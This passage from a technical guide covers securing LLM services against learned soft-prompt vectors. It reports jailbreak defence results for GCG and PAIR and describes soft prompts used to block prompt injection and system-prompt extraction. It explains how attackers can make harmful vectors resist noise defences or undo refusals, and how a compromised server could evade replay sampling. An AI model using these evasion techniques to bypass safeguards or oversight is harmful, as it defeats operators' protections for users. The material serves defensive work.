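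Tests by Ju and colleagues, and the object-detection study, showed that useful prompts also lose most or all of their effect. The method therefore does not separate harmful prompts from useful ones, and for most customers it would amount to refusing the prompt. Refusing openly is better, because the customer at least learns that the prompt isn't running.

Replacing a soft prompt with its nearest words is not always safe either. Experiments by Khashabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a soft prompt whose nearest words are a harmful instruction, so the operator must filter the resulting text. The operator must also take the words from a trusted embedding matrix, because anyone who can edit the matrix can make a learned vector one of its rows.

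### Adding noise

The other way is to add small random numbers to the vectors, in the hope that a finely tuned prompt stops working while ordinary words keep their meaning. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, tested this on jailbreaks written as text. They made ten noisy copies of the user's message and chose each of the first 20 tokens of the model's answer by majority vote among them. The model then wrote the rest of the answer from the original message, without noise.

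The table shows their results for Vicuna-13B, an older open model. The GCG attack uses an automated search to find a string of tokens, and PAIR uses another language model to write persuasive requests.

| Attack and noise level | Attacks that succeeded | Win rate on general requests | Prompts with all instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no noise | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| GCG, noise 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
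| GCG, noise 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| PAIR, no noise | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| PAIR, noise 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| PAIR, noise 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

Noise nearly eliminated the GCG attacks, but it also made the model follow instructions far less often. The noise worked less well against PAIR, whose requests read like normal text.

No published work appears to have tested this defence on soft prompts, harmful or useful, and it may well work worse on them. An attacker can add noise during training so that the prompt still works when noise is present. In the deadlock study, training still succeeded with noise about ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding entries.

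An attacker can make a soft prompt more resistant to added noise by lengthening its vectors. Suppose a harmful effect requires a vector's first number to exceed its second, and the difference is 0.4. If the operator adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number, the difference varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71, so the noise cancels the effect 29% of the time. If the attacker makes the vector five times as long, the difference is 2, and the same noise cancels the effect only 0.2% of the time.

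The design by Hase and colleagues adds noise only to the user's message, so it would leave vectors in the system message unchanged. It also stops after 20 tokens, whereas a soft prompt can act throughout the answer. Operators shouldn't rely on noise until someone has tested it on soft prompts trained to resist it.

### The case against a blanket ban

Most services have no need to accept soft prompts from strangers, but a ban on all soft prompts, though simple to state, would also prevent operators from using their own. Soft prompts need little storage or computation to serve. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) compared them with LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose. The two performed about equally well, but the adapters were about 328 times larger.

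Some soft prompts are safety measures. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) proposes about five learned vectors that a developer can put before the input when the model has to resist instructions hidden in documents, and leave out for other requests.

Yang and colleagues use a soft prompt of eight vectors to prevent a model from disclosing its system prompt. They train the soft prompt to direct more of the first output token's attention to the written instruction not to disclose the system prompt, to make the model refuse attempts to extract the system prompt, and to keep the model's answers to ordinary questions the same. The table shows average scores on Llama 3.1 8B, on scales from 1 to 10. A lower leak score is better.

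| Protection | Leak score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Written instruction and eight vectors | 1.40 | 7.13 |
| Soft prompt in place of the whole system prompt | 1.12 | 5.34 |

Random vectors gave almost no protection, so the protection came from the training. It was weaker against an attacker who kept refining the questions. In the hardest test, the researchers used the true system prompt to pick the most revealing answers, which a real attacker could not do. The similarity in meaning between those answers and the system prompt reached about 0.67. In the main test, it was 0.13 with the vectors and 0.68 with the written instruction alone. Most of the leaked material was paraphrased.

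The method by Pape and colleagues, in the third row of the table, replaces the text of the system prompt with trained vectors. In their own tests, none of 105 extraction queries recovered a hidden prompt. But auditors can't read the instructions either. The words nearest to the vectors were mostly the random tokens from which training had started. An operator that uses this method should keep the original text so that an auditor can compare its effect with that of the vectors.

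Alfarra and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors to make a model behave as if it had a guard, for phones that lack the memory to run both. The soft prompt should leave safe answers unchanged and replace unsafe ones with a refusal. One version of the training reduces the total variation distance between the prompted model and the guarded model, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any outcome. If this distance is 0.05 for some request, the prompted model's chance of giving a harmful answer is at most five percentage points higher than the guarded model's. This guarantee applies only to requests for which the distance is known, so it does not cover an unfamiliar jailbreak.

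On HarmBench, the vectors made two of the models about 20% safer, with less than 10% more computation and 1% more memory. On a separate set of jailbreaks, the gain was just over 5% for two models. LoRA adapters with the same number of parameters gained less at every learning rate tested. The vectors also worked when stored as 4-bit numbers.

Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 52.5% to 48.5% with one version of the training and to 45.1% with the other, although Alfarra and colleagues call the loss of usefulness minimal. Scores for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 65.4% and 67.7%. An operator with enough memory to run the guard itself may therefore do better to use it.

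These results justify exceptions for prompts an operator has approved, but not for unknown vectors. If an intruder or a faulty update removes a protective prompt, the protection disappears while the weights stay the same, so the absence of an expected hash from the log should trigger an alarm.

### A closed API that accepts only text

Suppose a company serves its own model, accepts only text and uses no soft prompts. Its allowlist is empty, which makes detection easier than in the other two cases. The company applies these controls in order:

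1. It turns the embedding field off and rejects requests that contain one.
2. Before each start, it verifies the signed weights and settings, and refuses to start if there are extra adapter or cache files.
3. It runs the exact-row test just before the first layer on every request.
4. A separate team replays a random 1% of requests on a trusted copy.
5. A separate model filters the output.

The company keeps the token IDs, answers, sampling seeds, software versions, hashes of all loaded files and results of the row test.

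The main remaining risk is that an intruder or employee who controls the server falsifies the row test or loads a cache prefix, then steers only a few answers. The 1% sample will almost certainly include at least one of 1,000 steered answers, but the chance that it includes any of ten is just under 10%. Even if it includes one, the replay has to detect the difference in that single answer.

If a row test fails and the company has ruled out rounding and scaling, it immediately moves traffic to a server built from the signed files. It disconnects the suspect server without restarting it, because a restart could erase the only copy of the vectors. It then saves that server's memory and cache, changes the access keys, and replays requests made since the last clean check to find the affected answers. If the only sign is a replay mismatch, the company rules out harmless causes before taking these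 steps.

### A company that loads a third party's soft prompt

A recruiting firm that wants to buy a soft prompt for ranking résumés should first test whether a written instruction works well enough, which would make the soft prompt unnecessary. If the instruction falls short, the firm should ask for the soft prompt in a safe file format with a signed manifest, along with the training data, code and starting values.

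The recruiter verifies the signature, opens the file on an isolated machine, and runs its tests with and without the prompt. It also trains its own version on data it has inspected. If the supplier's version is still clearly better, the recruiter can approve it for one model and one task. The server then checks the hash at every start and logs it with every request. For the first few weeks, the recruiter uses the prompt on a small share of applications, and people review the rankings.

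The recruiter keeps the supplier's original package, the test results, the approval record and the logged requests. For as long as the law allows, it should also store all résumés ranked using the prompt, since it would need them to correct an unfair decision.

The prompt could still have a trigger that none of the tests contained. If the supplier refuses to share the training data, the recruiter can't check the prompt's origin either, and should not use the prompt for decisions about people.

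If reviewers notice a suspicious pattern, the recruiter removes the prompt, deletes its hash from the allowlist and empties the cache. Removing the prompt doesn't change earlier rankings, so the recruiter reruns the stored résumés without it, and people review every application whose outcome changes. The recruiter should also tell the supplier and give other customers the hash so that they can check for the same file.

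### A shared server whose customers send embeddings

This is the hardest case, because unknown vectors are part of the service. The provider should run it on separate machines from its text-only service, with patched software and a separate login for each customer. After that, the order of the checks matters:

1. The gateway checks the size, shape and number format of the vectors, and refuses sparse tables and values that are not finite.
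2. It allows vectors only in the user's message, because in a system message they could compete with the provider's own instructions.
3. The server runs the exact-row test. If every vector matches, it decodes them and filters the text.
4. If some don't match, the server compares their hash with the prompts that this customer has registered. It refuses unregistered ones unless the customer's contract allows them.
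5. For unregistered vectors that it does accept, the server disables tools, limits the length of answers and filters the output more strictly.

Each customer needs a separate cache. The cache key must also depend on the vectors, because all vector inputs of the same length can have identical placeholder tokens. Otherwise, one customer's request might reuse a cache entry computed from another customer's vectors.

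Customers who disguise their text for privacy must filter it on their own machines before disguising it, and the provider has to trust them to do so. For every request, the provider keeps the customer's identity, the hashes and the answers, and it keeps the vectors for a limited time.

The largest remaining risk is that a customer uses vectors to undo the model's refusals. A few vectors may be enough, and the provider can't tell their purpose from the input. The main protection is then the output filter, which will miss harm that doesn't show in a single answer. A provider that cannot accept this risk should offer only registered prompts.

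When the filter raises an alarm, the provider suspends that customer's access to the embedding field and keeps the service running for everyone else. It saves the vectors, deletes the customer's cache and searches the logs for their hash under other accounts. An analyst then runs the request with and without the vectors on an isolated machine. If the harmful answer appears only with the vectors, the provider blocks the hash. It also reviews the customer's other requests, because changing one number in the vectors produces a new hash that the block would miss.

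If a malformed table causes a crash, the caller may have run code on the server. The provider should then treat the whole machine as compromised and check the answers sent to every customer since the crash.
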